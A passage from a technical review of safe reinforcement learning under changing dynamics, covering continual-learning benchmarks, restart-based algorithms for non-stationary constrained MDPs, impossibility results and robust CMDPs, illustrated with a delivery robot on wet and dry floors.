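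On the cheetah, the algorithms that ignored cost during training earned the most reward, but their cost was more than seven times that of any constrained algorithm. CPO kept its cost low but forgot the most. Safe EWC had the lowest cost, and only experience replay, which mixes stored experience into each update, forgot slightly less (0.173). Replay had a final reward of only 505, however, so it had learned little that it could forget.

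In Safe Continual World, no algorithm combined high success with low cost. CPO succeeded on 85% of attempts. Safe EWC incurred a little over a third of CPO's cost but succeeded on only 14%.

PPO-Lagrangian and PID control may have failed at the tasks partly because their cost limit was almost impossible to meet. Coursey and colleagues chose a limit of 25 because a 25-degree tilt seemed acceptable. But these algorithms normally apply the limit to the total cost over an episode, which here lasts 500 steps. If they did so in these experiments, the limit allowed an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees, and a mug lying on its side for a single step would exceed it.

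### Why protecting low-cost weights did not help

CF-EWC's costs were close to those of plain EWC in every benchmark. On the ant, CF-EWC's cost was 11,209 and plain EWC's was 11,062, compared with 312 for Safe EWC. Coursey and colleagues conclude that letting an agent forget unsafe behaviour is not enough to make it safe.

One reason is that CF-EWC's reward contains no cost, so the agent learns to speed on its first task and has little safe behaviour to protect afterward. Letting the weights that cause speeding change more freely doesn't slow the agent down either, because training then moves them toward whatever earns more reward.

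The correction is also weak when the cost is 0 or 1, because an unsafe step still counts half as much as a safe one. If the agent is above the speed limit at nearly every step, CF-EWC is almost the same as plain EWC with half the penalty. The correction is much stronger for a fallen mug, which reduces a step's weight to 1/91, but CF-EWC's cost in Safe Continual World was only 3% below that of plain EWC.

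Another variant put the cost penalty in the training loss instead of the reward. Its results on the cheetah matched those of plain EWC to the last reported digit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms, but more likely it had no effect. Recorded costs are fixed numbers, so adding them to the loss doesn't change its gradient with respect to the weights.

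### Cost spikes after a change

The clearest sign of trouble in the training curves was a jump in CPO's cost when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, although the mug and the rule about it had not changed. The cost jumped again when the arm returned to the button later in the sequence. Safe EWC had no such spikes.

Coursey and colleagues interpret this as catastrophic forgetting of the constraint. Forgetting can't fully explain the first spike, because CPO had never trained on the button. A policy that avoids the mug on the way to a faucet may hit it on the way to a button. The second spike is better evidence of forgetting, since CPO had already learned the task. Neither spike shows the effect of changed dynamics alone, because the goal and the reward also change with the task.

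Safe EWC's smooth curve is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Its success rate was 39% on the button and at most 3% on the other two tasks, and an arm that rarely completes its movement has fewer chances to knock over a mug. Over all of the button training, Safe EWC's total cost was 42,172, five times CPO's 8,388. CPO's spikes were short, and it was otherwise much safer on that task.

Stopping the agent from learning makes it possible to test the effect of a change in dynamics without any forgetting. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) did this in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated diabetes patients, who differ in how their bodies respond to insulin. They trained eight constrained algorithms on one patient per group, froze the policies and tested them on other patients.

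Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients' blood glucose in the target range more than 80% of the time, but none did so with new patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, with CPO dropping from 87% to 77% and PPO-Lagrangian from 85% to 75%. The eighth algorithm reached only about 37% even in training. Time in range is a clinical measure, not the cost that the algorithms constrained, but the result suggests that a change in dynamics can make a policy less safe even without forgetting.

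### How strong the evidence is

PPO's costs on the cheetah and the ant exceed those of the constrained algorithms by far too much to be noise. The comparison is much less clear in Safe Continual World. PPO averaged 112,210 there and CPO 68,818, but PPO's standard deviation across seeds and tasks was 245,724, and its cost on the button task was about half of CPO's. Comparisons among the safer algorithms are also uncertain. Safe EWC's average cost on the cheetah was about 100 lower than CPO's, but its standard deviation was 452, and when the cheetah had no front leg, Safe EWC's cost was 359 and CPO's was 39.

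In the 2025 paper, the ranking on that task was reversed, with a cost of 17 for Safe EWC and 630 for CPO. The two papers used different training settings, so the ranking may depend on tuning. Their results agree on the ant, but CPO's costs there are the same in both papers, to within rounding, so the later result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

It is also unclear how much EWC contributed to Safe EWC's results. Adding EWC to PPO left normalised forgetting on the cheetah unchanged at 0.242. Forgetting fell to 0.221 with CF-EWC's importance estimate and to 0.180 with Safe EWC's cost penalty. Coursey and colleagues did not test that penalty without EWC. They had suggested in 2025 that Safe EWC might forget less because it settled sooner on a slower, steadier way of running. If so, an ordinary cost penalty without EWC might have done just as well.

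Algorithms with no special protection against forgetting sometimes did well too. On the intact cheetah, PPO with PID control lost 273 points of reward between visits, compared with 363 for Safe EWC. On the ant, PPO with PID control had a normalised forgetting of 0.013, compared with 0.051 for Safe EWC and 0.303 for CPO. Most algorithms forgot little on the ant because they were still improving when the task changed. CPO learned faster, so it had more performance to lose. On the cheetah, CPO also used a larger network and a learning rate more than three times that of the others, so its forgetting may have little to do with how it handles the constraint.

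The choice of tasks limits the conclusions further. In the speed benchmarks, a robot that moves badly is automatically safe, so a low cost can reflect poor learning. The changes are deliberately abrupt and severe. Coursey and colleagues had found that a single policy could solve every task when the changes were milder, such as changes in mass or friction. The sequences also return to old tasks, which favors agents that remember them. An agent may do better to discard what it learned under old conditions if those conditions never come back.

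EWC also needs a signal that a task has ended, because that is when it saves the weights. This may not be a serious obstacle when the tasks look different. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent that inferred which of ten Atari games it was playing, and it scored only modestly better when told. But if a floor looks the same wet or dry, its appearance can't show that the task has changed.

The benchmarks limit only expected cost. Coursey and colleagues leave open how to handle limits that an agent must never break, where forgetting even one safe response could be unacceptable.

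### Measuring safety on earlier tasks

A more direct test of the definition would freeze the policy after each task and measure its cost on every task so far. Let $C_{k,j}$ be the expected cost on task $j$ of the policy that the agent has after training on task $k$. The agent has kept its constraints if

$$C_{k,j} \le d^{(j)} \quad \text{for every } j \le k,$$

and $C_{k,j} - C_{j,j}$ measures how much safety it has lost on task $j$ since learning it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested reward this way, by scoring their agent on all ten games at regular intervals without letting it learn from the tests.

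Total training cost may not show such a loss. After moving from the wet floor to the dry one with ordinary training, the robot with a moisture sensor crashes on 10% of its trips, which is exactly its limit. Only a test on the wet floor would reveal that its crash rate there has risen to 15%. If the floor gets wet again for 1,000 trips and the robot relearns after 50 of them, it has about 2.5 extra crashes, which are easy to overlook in a total of 102.5.

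Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a robot arm in simulation to reach four targets, randomly varying the stiffness and damping of its joints. They then let the policy adapt on the real arm, one target at a time. The policy incurred a cost when it turned a joint past its safety limit. After each round of adaptation, they froze the policy and measured its reward and cost on the current target and the other three.

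When training used EWC but ignored cost, the arm learned to move faster, overshot its targets and hit its joint limits. When training accounted for cost but didn't use EWC, the arm did well on the current target but worse on the others. Only the combination improved on the original policy across all four targets, as measured by the sum of reward and cost. The combination was slower to become safe on targets where the original policy was poor, because EWC discouraged changes to that policy. The dynamics changed only once in this experiment, between simulation and reality, so it is better evidence about remembering targets than about handling repeated changes in dynamics.

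*Who Improves the Robot?*, a 2026 review of self-improving robots, draws on this experiment and the Coursey benchmarks, and concludes that an agent can retain its performance on a task without retaining its safety.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, measured the loss of safety separately from the loss of reward. Their agent learned to cross a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole, then trained on a second map with the holes in different places. The table shows how the final policies performed on the first map, averaged over ten seeds.

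| Training on the second map | Safe runs on the first map | Average reward on the first map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 10% | 0.00 |
| PPO with EWC | 60% | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 |

All three methods earned the maximum reward of 1 on the second map. EWC's results vary as much as they would if six of the ten seeds were always safe and the other four never were. EWC's penalty discourages changes to important weights, but a strong enough reward can still outweigh it.

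SafeAdapt replaces the penalty with hard limits on the policy's weights. It calculates a range for each weight from a list of every state in which some action could lead into a hole. As long as all the weights stay within their ranges, the policy's most probable action is safe in every listed state. During training on the new map, the algorithm moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge.

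A second experiment, in which the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, showed why test runs alone may not be enough. After retraining with ordinary PPO or EWC, the agent never took a poisoned apple in test runs on the old map. But it would have chosen an unsafe action in about 7% of the states where a mistake was possible. It didn't reach those states during the tests.

SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent can still make mistakes while learning the new one. The guarantee also requires a finite number of states, a policy that always takes its most probable action, and at least one action in each dangerous state that carries no risk. The delivery robot has no such action, because even a slow trip on a dry floor ends in a crash 2% of the time.

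## Restarting the learner to keep up with change

Protecting old skills helps if old conditions return. If they may not, the agent can instead discard its data at regular intervals and learn again from recent experience. Ding and Lavaei proved early guarantees for this approach in CMDPs whose dynamics, rewards and costs all change between episodes, as did Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*.

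### Measuring change, regret and violation

Any such guarantee has to depend on how much the environment changes. The variation budget $B$ is an upper bound on the total change over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Wei and colleagues add up three parts, $B = B_r + B_c + B_p$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
B_r &= \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{s,a} \big| r_{k,h}(s,a) - r_{k+1,h}(s,a) \big|, \\
B_c &= \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{s,a} \big| c_{k,h}(s,a) - c_{k+1,h}(s,a) \big|, \\
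B_p &= \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{s,a} \big\| P_{k,h}(\cdot \mid s,a) - P_{k+1,h}(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\|_1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line adds up the changes in the probabilities of all possible next states.

Suppose each trip of the delivery robot is an episode with one choice, and the cost of each speed is its crash probability. Each switch between a dry and a wet floor changes the crash probability of a fast trip by 0.3, which adds 0.3 to $B$. If "crashed" is a state instead, the switch changes the dynamics and adds 0.6, because the probabilities of crashing and arriving each change by 0.3. The examples below use the first version, so ten switches give $B = 3$.

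Two totals measure how well the agent copes. With $\pi_k$ for the policy it uses in episode $k$ and $\pi_k^\star$ for the best policy that meets that episode's limit, they are

$$\text{Dynamic regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( J_k(\pi_k^\star) - J_k(\pi_k) \big), \qquad \text{Long-run violation} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( J_{c,k}(\pi_k) - d_k \big)\Big).$$

Costs below the limit in one episode can offset costs above it in another. Suppose the robot makes 50 dry trips with an expected cost of 0.02 each and 50 wet trips with an expected cost of 0.18 each. The total is $1 + 9 = 10$ expected crashes in 100 trips, which is exactly what a limit of 0.1 per trip allows, so the long-run violation is zero.

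To produce those numbers, the robot would have to go slow on every dry trip and fast on 29% of the wet ones, the reverse of what it should do. Its dynamic regret is 80, which reflects the problem only as lost reward. Positive violation, another name for the hard violation described earlier, counts only the excess over the limit and comes to $50 \times 0.08 = 4$ crashes.

### How much data to keep

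Restarting often leaves an agent with little data, while restarting rarely leaves it with data from conditions that no longer hold. As a rough calculation, suppose the robot restarts every $W$ trips and its estimates are off by $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trips. The errors within one window add up to about $2\sqrt{W}$. Over $K$ trips there are $K/W$ windows, so the total error from having too little data is about $2K/\sqrt{W}$.

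A change partway through a window also makes the earlier data in that window misleading until the next restart, which is at most $W$ trips away. The total error from stale data is therefore at most about $BW$. For 100,000 trips with ten switches, the two errors are:

| Restart every | Too little data | Stale data, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trips | 63,200 | 30 | 63,300 |
| 100 trips | 20,000 | 300 | 20,300 |
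| 1,000 trips | 6,300 | 3,000 | 9,300 |
| 10,000 trips | 2,000 | 30,000 | 32,000 |

The sum is smallest when $W = (K/B)^{2/3}$, or about 1,036 trips here, where it equals $3K^{2/3}B^{1/3}$. Ding and Lavaei use the same window, apart from factors for the numbers of states and actions, when there are few enough states for a table. Setting $W$ this way requires knowing $B$.

### The restarted primal-dual method

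Ding and Lavaei's algorithm keeps the usual loop of policy and multiplier updates but resets two parts of it on separate schedules. In each episode, the agent does the following:

1. Every $L$ episodes, it resets the policy so that all actions are equally likely, and sets its value estimates to zero.
2. It multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp\big(\alpha\,(Q_r - \lambda Q_c)\big)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are its estimates of the reward and cost to come after that action, and $\alpha$ is a step size.
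3. It runs the policy for one episode and records the rewards and costs.
4. It updates the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d_k - \xi\lambda)$, keeping it between zero and a cap $\chi$. The term $\xi\lambda$ pulls the multiplier toward zero.
5. It re-estimates $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ optimistically, using only the data since the last evaluation restart. These restarts come every $W$ episodes.

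The algorithm never resets the multiplier, which records how far past costs have exceeded the limit. Resetting it would erase excess cost that the agent still has to offset by keeping later costs below the limit.

For the robot's 100,000 trips, the theory sets $W$ to about 1,300 trips and $L$ to about 470. After each policy reset, the robot goes back to tossing a fair coin, which on a wet floor means a crash rate of 0.275, nearly three times the limit. The resets happen on schedule, even if the floor has been wet for weeks.

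The guarantee requires the agent to know two budgets: $B$, and a bound on the total change in the best policy from episode to episode. The second does not follow from the first, because a tiny change in the environment can reverse which action is best. The agent also needs one of two kinds of information about the constraint:

- **Local budgets.** The agent knows how much the costs and dynamics change between one restart and the next, and some policy meets the limit in every episode. Ding and Lavaei suggest this for energy systems and supply chains, where forecasts of demand are usually available. The multiplier has no cap in this case, so the pull toward zero is needed to keep it stable.
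- **Uniform strict feasibility.** This is the condition from the earlier section, with a margin $\gamma$ that the agent knows. The agent can then cap the multiplier at $2H/\gamma$ and drop the pull.

The robot's margin is 0.05 if the floor is always either dry or wet. If the floor might ice over, neither condition holds and the theorems do not apply.

### Non-stationary Triple-Q

Wei and colleagues' algorithm stores estimates of future reward and future utility in two tables, without estimating the transition probabilities. Utility is a signal that must stay above a threshold $\rho$. The robot's utility could be 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for a crash, with a threshold of 0.9.

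The algorithm divides the run into frames of $K^{0.6}/B^{2/3}$ episodes, about 480 trips for the robot. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest value of $Q + (Z/\eta)\,C$, where $Q$ and $C$ are the two table entries. $Z$ is a "virtual queue", and $Z/\eta$ serves as the multiplier. After each step, the agent updates both entries and adds two bonuses, one that shrinks as it gathers data and one that allows for change within the frame.

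At the end of a frame, the agent sets its visit counts to zero and both tables to their highest possible value, $H$. It keeps the queue and updates it:

$$Z \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; Z + \rho + \epsilon - \bar C\big),$$

where $\bar C$ is the average estimated utility over the frame. The queue grows when utility falls short of the threshold. The term $\epsilon$ tightens the constraint, so the agent aims for slightly more safety than it needs.

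Ding and Lavaei warn that methods like Q-learning, which look for a single best action, may not suit CMDPs because the best policy usually randomizes. Triple-Q chooses a single action each time, so the robot would mix speeds only by switching between them over time. Both performance measures permit this because they are totals across trips. A fast trip on a dry floor exceeds the limit by 0.1 but earns 3.33 more than the best permitted policy, which counts as negative regret. Slow trips offset both amounts.

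Restarting usually worsens the regret rate, which goes from $\sqrt{K}$ to $K^{2/3}$ in unconstrained problems. The rate for Triple-Q stays at $K^{4/5}$ because the original version for fixed environments already worked in frames.

### Learning the budget with a second layer

A designer rarely knows in advance how much an environment will change, so Wei and colleagues try different guesses at $B$. They divide the run into epochs of $K^{5/9}$ episodes, about 600 trips for the robot, and start a fresh copy of the restarting Triple-Q algorithm in each epoch with one guess. Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards may change, picks the guess from a short list and updates the probability of choosing each one after every epoch.

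The difficulty is how to score a guess. If the score were the reward earned, Exp3 would favour guesses that lead the agent to break the constraint. Giving a score of zero to every epoch that breaks it would treat a near miss like a disaster. Wei and colleagues use

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} R + G/K^{1/9} & \text{if the epoch met the constraint,} \\ G/K^{1/9} & \text{if it did not,} \end{cases}$$

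where $R$ and $G$ are the total reward and utility of the epoch. Reward counts only if the epoch was safe enough, and a small violation scores better than a large one.

### What the rates promise

The table shows how each bound depends on $K$ and $B$, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. "Linear" means the agent estimates values from features of the state, which allows very large state spaces. In Ding and Lavaei's rows, $B$ also includes the change in the best policy.

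| Method | Knows the budget? | Regret | Long-run violation | Regret bound is informative if $B$ grows more slowly than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, table, strict feasibility | Yes | $K^{2/3}B^{1/3}$ | $K^{2/3}B^{1/3}$ | $K$ |
| Ding and Lavaei, table, local budgets | Yes | $K^{3/4}B^{1/3}$ | $K^{3/4}B^{1/3}$ | $K^{3/4}$ |
| Ding and Lavaei, linear | Yes | $K^{3/4}B^{1/3}$ | $K^{3/4}B^{1/3}$ | $K^{3/4}$ |
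| Wei and colleagues, table | Yes | $K^{4/5}B^{1/3}$ | 0 for large $K$ | $K^{3/5}$ |
| Wei and colleagues, table | No | $K^{8/9}B^{1/3}$ | 0 for large $K$ | $K^{1/3}$ |
| Wei and colleagues, linear | Yes | $K^{3/4}B^{1/4}$ | 0 for large $K$ | $K$ |
| Wei and colleagues, linear | No | $K^{7/8}B^{1/4}$ | 0 for large $K$ | $K^{1/2}$ |

In the second row, the designer can lower the regret to $K^{2/3}B^{1/3}$ by letting the violation rise to $K^{5/6}B^{1/3}$. Wei and colleagues' comparison lists only the $K^{3/4}B^{1/3}$ rate for Ding and Lavaei, which makes the earlier method look weaker than it is under strict feasibility.

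The last column matters most for an agent that never stops working. Regret can't exceed the largest possible reward times $K$, so a bound that grows as fast as $K$ or faster doesn't show that the agent is learning. The bound $K^{4/5}B^{1/3}$ grows more slowly than $K$ only if the total change $B$ grows more slowly than $K^{3/5}$, which means that changes have to become rarer or smaller as the run goes on.

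If the floor switches every 1,000 trips forever, then $B = 0.0003K$ and the bound grows as $K^{17/15}$, so the robot has no guarantee. Even if the number of switches grows only as $\sqrt{K}$, the bound is of order $K^{29/30}$. Halving the bound on average regret per trip would then take about a billion times as many trips.

The best rate in the table, $K^{2/3}B^{1/3}$, degrades less. With steady change it grows in proportion to $K$, so the average regret stays below a constant, which is small if change is slow and the hidden factors are modest. According to a lower bound by Besbes and colleagues, cited in *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026), no algorithm can improve on this rate using the variation budget alone, even without constraints or states.

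### How long a run zero violation needs

Wei and colleagues get zero violation from the tightening $\epsilon$. Over the whole run it builds up a reserve of $K\epsilon$, which is of order $K^{4/5}$. The errors it has to cover grow more slowly, so the reserve exceeds them once $K$ is large enough. The theorem requires

$$K \ge \left( \frac{16\sqrt{S A H^6 \iota^3}}{\delta} \right)^{5}, \qquad \iota = 128 \log\big(\sqrt{2SAH}\, K\big),$$

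where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ is the margin of the safest policy. $K$ must also be at least $e^{1/\delta}$, which is a much weaker condition here.

The robot's problem is about as small as a CMDP can be, with one state, two actions, one step per episode and a margin of 0.05 on the wet floor. Solving the condition by trial and error, since $K$ appears on both sides, gives about $10^{44}$ trips. A robot making one trip per second since the Big Bang would have made about $4 \times 10^{17}$. The proof also has a factor of $B^{1/3}$ inside the bracket, which raises the number further if $B$ is above 1. When the budget is unknown, the fifth power becomes a ninth.

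The condition ensures that the tightening uses at most half the margin. For a run of a million trips with $B = 1$, the formula would tighten the robot's limit by about 57,000 crashes per trip, although a trip can have at most one crash.

Constants in such proofs are usually loose, and the algorithm may well work on much shorter runs. In Wei and colleagues' simulated grid world, it quickly learned a good policy that met the constraint. An algorithm designed for changing environments without constraints and one designed for constraints in a fixed environment both failed to meet it. But this evidence is experimental, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for any run short enough to carry out. "Zero" violation also refers to the long-run total, so slack in some episodes can still cancel violations in others. The fixed-environment guarantee of zero violation described earlier was stronger,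 because it held in every episode.

### Why arbitrary change defeats every algorithm

All these bounds assume a limit on the amount of change. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) shows what goes wrong without such a limit. In its game, an agent repeatedly chooses between a risky action and a safe one, while an opponent makes each round mild or harsh. The agent's average penalty must not exceed zero.

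| | Mild round | Harsh round |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action | Reward 1, penalty −1 | Reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Safe action | Reward 0, penalty −1 | Reward −1, penalty −1 |

The opponent plays harsh rounds until the agent has taken the risky action in at most three quarters of all rounds so far. If the agent's share never falls that low, its average penalty stays around 1/2 or higher, and it violates the constraint forever.

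If it does get there, the opponent switches to mild rounds until half of all rounds have been mild. Taking the risky action in every round would then have been fine, with an average penalty of zero and an average reward of 1. But the agent avoided the risky action in at least a quarter of the first half, so it has earned at most 7/8 per round. The opponent then starts again. However long the game lasts, the agent's average regret keeps returning to at least 1/8.

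*Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* (2022) proves that the impossibility holds even if the agent sees each round's reward and constraint before it acts. The agent's problem is that it does not know future rewards and constraints.

Mannor and colleagues also showed that an agent in this game can still guarantee an average reward of $1 - q$, where $q$ is the share of harsh rounds. If half the rounds are harsh, the guarantee is 1/2, compared with the 1 that was possible in hindsight. No strategy can guarantee more for every $q$.

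The result depends on comparing the agent with a policy that meets the constraint only on average, because such a policy can use slack from rounds that have not happened yet. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) notes that later researchers responded by comparing the agent with a decision that meets the constraint in every round. Ding and Lavaei also require their comparison policies to meet the constraint in every episode, as do Wei and colleagues.

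The earlier rubber matting example shows the difference. A robot that goes fast on 4 trips in 9 before the matting arrives earns 3,333 less reward than a policy that anticipates the matting, but no less than the best policy that keeps to the limit on each trip.

A variation budget is not enough when one allowance has to last the whole run. *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (Liu, Jiang and Li, 2022) gives an example that applies to a robot with enough charge for half of its $T$ possible deliveries. Each delivery earns 1 in the first half of the run and either $1 + \Delta$ or $1 - \Delta$ in the second.

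The robot will have saved too little charge if it uses at least half early and the reward then rises, or too much if it uses less than half and the reward then falls. In either case it can lose $T\Delta/4$, which grows in proportion to the length of the run, even though the environment has changed only once and the variation budget is just $\Delta$. Liu, Jiang and Li therefore add a second measure of change, the sum of each round's distance from the average over the run.

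### Bounds that worsen gradually

Stradi and colleagues use a similar measure to avoid the impossibility result, while still making the harder comparison with a policy that meets the constraint only on average. Their "corruption" $C$ is the total distance of every episode's average rewards or costs from one fixed reference, chosen to minimize that total. They prove that regret and positive violation are both of order $\sqrt{K} + C$. With no change, this is the usual rate for a fixed environment. With arbitrary change, $C$ can be proportional to $K$, which makes the bound uninformative, as the impossibility result requires.

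Their algorithm takes the averages of past rewards and costs and widens the margin of error around them. After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the margin is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{C}{N} + \frac{C}{K}.$$

The first term is the usual sampling error. The second covers the most that a total distortion of $C$ could shift an average of $N$ observations, and the third covers the gap between the reference and the true average over the run. In every episode, the agent solves the linear program with optimistic rewards and costs. It never has to discard data, because the margin allows for the bad observations.

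If $C$ is unknown, the agent runs about $\log_2 K$ copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess for $C$ (2, 4, 8 and so on). A master algorithm selects which copy to follow, and penalises violations heavily enough that breaking the limit for extra reward doesn't make a copy more likely to be selected.

For the robot, the variation $B$ depends on how many times the floor switches, while the corruption $C$ depends on how long the floor stays out of its usual condition.

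| 100,000 trips | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| One switch, halfway through | 0.3 | 16,500 |
| 300 single wet trips, scattered among dry ones | 180 | 99 |

Restarting works well when changes are rare and lasting, as in the first case, but the corruption bound is useless there. For brief disturbances like those in the second case, the corruption bound works well and restarting is useless, because a restart would come long after each puddle had dried.

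However, Stradi and colleagues keep the dynamics fixed. The wet floor fits their setting only because the example treats each speed's crash probability as its cost. If a crash puts the robot in a different state that it must recover from before going on, the wet floor changes the dynamics and the bound no longer applies. The restart methods cover changes in both costs and dynamics.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

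Much of the newer work with constraints drops the states and studies a single repeated choice, known as a bandit problem. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* improves on the 2024 result by leaving changes in reward out of $C$, so rewards can change arbitrarily without weakening the bounds.

If the agent sees what every action would have cost, regret and positive violation are both of order $\sqrt{K} + C$. If it sees only the cost of the action it took, as the robot does, the regret bound becomes $\sqrt{K} + C\sqrt{K}$. This bound is informative only if $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$. The agent has to try an action to find out that it has become safe again.

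Another approach allows the constraints to change arbitrarily but guarantees only a fraction of the best reward. With this approach, *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and Castiglioni, 2024) keeps long-run violation to order $\sqrt{K}$. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) bounds violation without requiring a strictly safe policy.

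In the bandit version, the fraction is typically $\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the margin of a policy that is strictly safe in every round. An agent that follows the best policy with this probability and the safe policy otherwise meets the constraint in every round, since the best policy can exceed the limit by at most 1. With a margin of 0.05, the robot would be guaranteed 4.8% of the best reward. Always going slow does better, earning 40% of the highest possible reward.

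Si Salem criticises restarts because the designer has to fix the schedule in advance, and a fixed schedule does badly when change is irregular. His bandit algorithm instead adjusts its action probabilities a little after every round and never discards what it has learned. If the agent knows the budgets, dynamic regret matches the best possible rate of $K^{2/3}V^{1/3}$, where $V$ counts only changes in the main objective. If the agent doesn't know them, the rate is $K^{7/9}V^{1/3}$. Long-run violation is of order $\sqrt{K}$ in both cases, although this bound lets rounds below the constraint limit offset rounds above it. The constraints may change arbitrarily as long as one fixed policy is always strictly safe. For the robot on dry and wet floors, always going slow is such a policy.

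Bounds on totals also don't determine how the agent behaves along the way. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) studies environments that change in a regular cycle, such as online advertising markets that vary with the time of day. In standard software, the policy update uses a learned cost critic, while the multiplier update uses measured costs. When conditions change, the measurements respond at once but the critic lags. If this mismatch is large enough and varies at about twice the frequency at which the policy and multiplier naturally oscillate, their oscillations grow instead of dying out.

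A large multiplier step size relative to the policy's makes this resonance more likely, and the default multiplier step size in three widely used code libraries is more than 100 times the policy's. Lowering it helps, but the multiplier then follows real changes more slowly. Using the same cost estimate for the multiplier and policy updates removes the resonance, but causes a constant error if the estimate is biased. Baelde proves these results only for a simplified model close to the solution, but a neural network agent showed the same oscillation, and a shared estimate suppressed it.

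Changing dynamics remain the least developed case. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) observes that research on arbitrarily changing losses almost always keeps the transition probabilities fixed, and that regret bounds based on corruption usually grow with the total deviation. For problems without a cost limit, the paper instead assumes that the agent knows which steps of an episode can change. The regret bound then does not depend on how extreme the changes at those steps are. This assumption would fit a robot whose route crosses one corridor that sometimes floods, but not a robot in a building where any floor might get wet.

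## Planning for the worst case in a range of dynamics

An agent that restarts learning after each change still breaks its limit until it has learned the new dynamics. A more cautious designer can choose in advance a single policy that stays within the limit under every set of dynamics the agent might face. The designer has to know which dynamics are possible, but not when or how often they will change.

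This problem is called a robust CMDP. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the range of possible dynamics, and $J_P$ and $J_{c,P}$ are the expected reward and cost under dynamics $P$, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_{c,P}(\pi) \le d.$$

Suppose the delivery robot's range of dynamics contains the dry floor and the wet one. The robot's reward is the same on both floors, but its crash rate is always higher on the wet one, so the best policy is the one already found for the wet floor. That policy goes fast on 1 trip in 9 and earns 4.67 per trip.

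On a wet floor, this caution doesn't reduce the robot's reward, because no permitted policy gets more. On a dry floor, the robot gets 30% less than the 6.67 it could have, and crashes on only 4% of its trips. The caution keeps its expected crash rate within the limit on every trip, even if the floor changes constantly, whereas the restart methods only bound totals over the whole run.

### Setting the range

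Designers usually centre the range on an estimate $\hat P$ of the dynamics. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the typical form,

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\, P : D(P_s, \hat P_s) \le \epsilon_s \text{ for every state } s \,\},$$

where $P_s$ stands for the transition probabilities out of state $s$ and $D$ is some measure of distance between probabilities. When the range is a neighbourhood of an estimate like this, researchers often call the problem "distributionally robust".

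If the range comes from data and contains the true dynamics with probability 95%, the policy achieves at least its worst-case reward with at least that probability. The same reasoning applies to the cost limit. But Grand-Clément assumes that all the data come from one fixed environment, so a range built from dry-floor data accounts for sampling error but not for wet floors. The designer has to add wet floors to the range deliberately, and each addition reduces the reward.

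| Range | Share of fast trips | Reward per trip | Crash rate if the floor is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, known exactly | 44% | 6.67 | 0.10 |
| Dry floor, estimated from 1,000 trips at each speed | 27% | 5.61 | 0.07 |
| Dry or wet | 11% | 4.67 | 0.04 |
| Dry, wet or oily | 3% | 4.17 | 0.025 |
| Any of these, or icy | No policy meets the limit | – | – |

The second row uses the earlier margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$. On an oily floor, fast trips crash with probability 0.8 and slow trips with probability 0.08. On ice, even slow trips crash with probability 0.15.

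### Independence across states

Most methods assume the range is rectangular, which means the worst case can combine any permitted dynamics in one state with any permitted dynamics in another. A range with this independence between states is called $s$-rectangular. If the dynamics can also be chosen independently for each action in a state, the range is $(s,a)$-rectangular.

Planning for the worst case can make a policy too cautious. Suppose half of the robot's trips use a north corridor and half use a south one, and a cleaner always keeps exactly one of them wet, but the robot doesn't know which. If the robot goes fast on a fraction $f$ of its trips, its average crash rate is $0.035 + 0.315f$, so it can go fast on 21% of them and earn 5.24. A rectangular range that allows each corridor to be wet must also allow both to be wet at once, which brings the robot back to going fast on 11% of its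 trips and earning 4.67.

Designers accept this because the alternative is much harder to compute. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case reward of a given policy can be NP-hard. The best policy may also have to depend on the past, even with only two possible sets of dynamics and no cost limit. With a rectangular range, dynamic programming can find the worst case one state at a time.

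### Why the Lagrangian method loses its footing

In an ordinary CMDP, fixing the multiplier leaves an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, and the duality gap is zero. The robust version of the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_P(\pi) - \lambda \Big( \max_{P' \in \mathcal{U}} J_{c,P'}(\pi) - d \Big),$$

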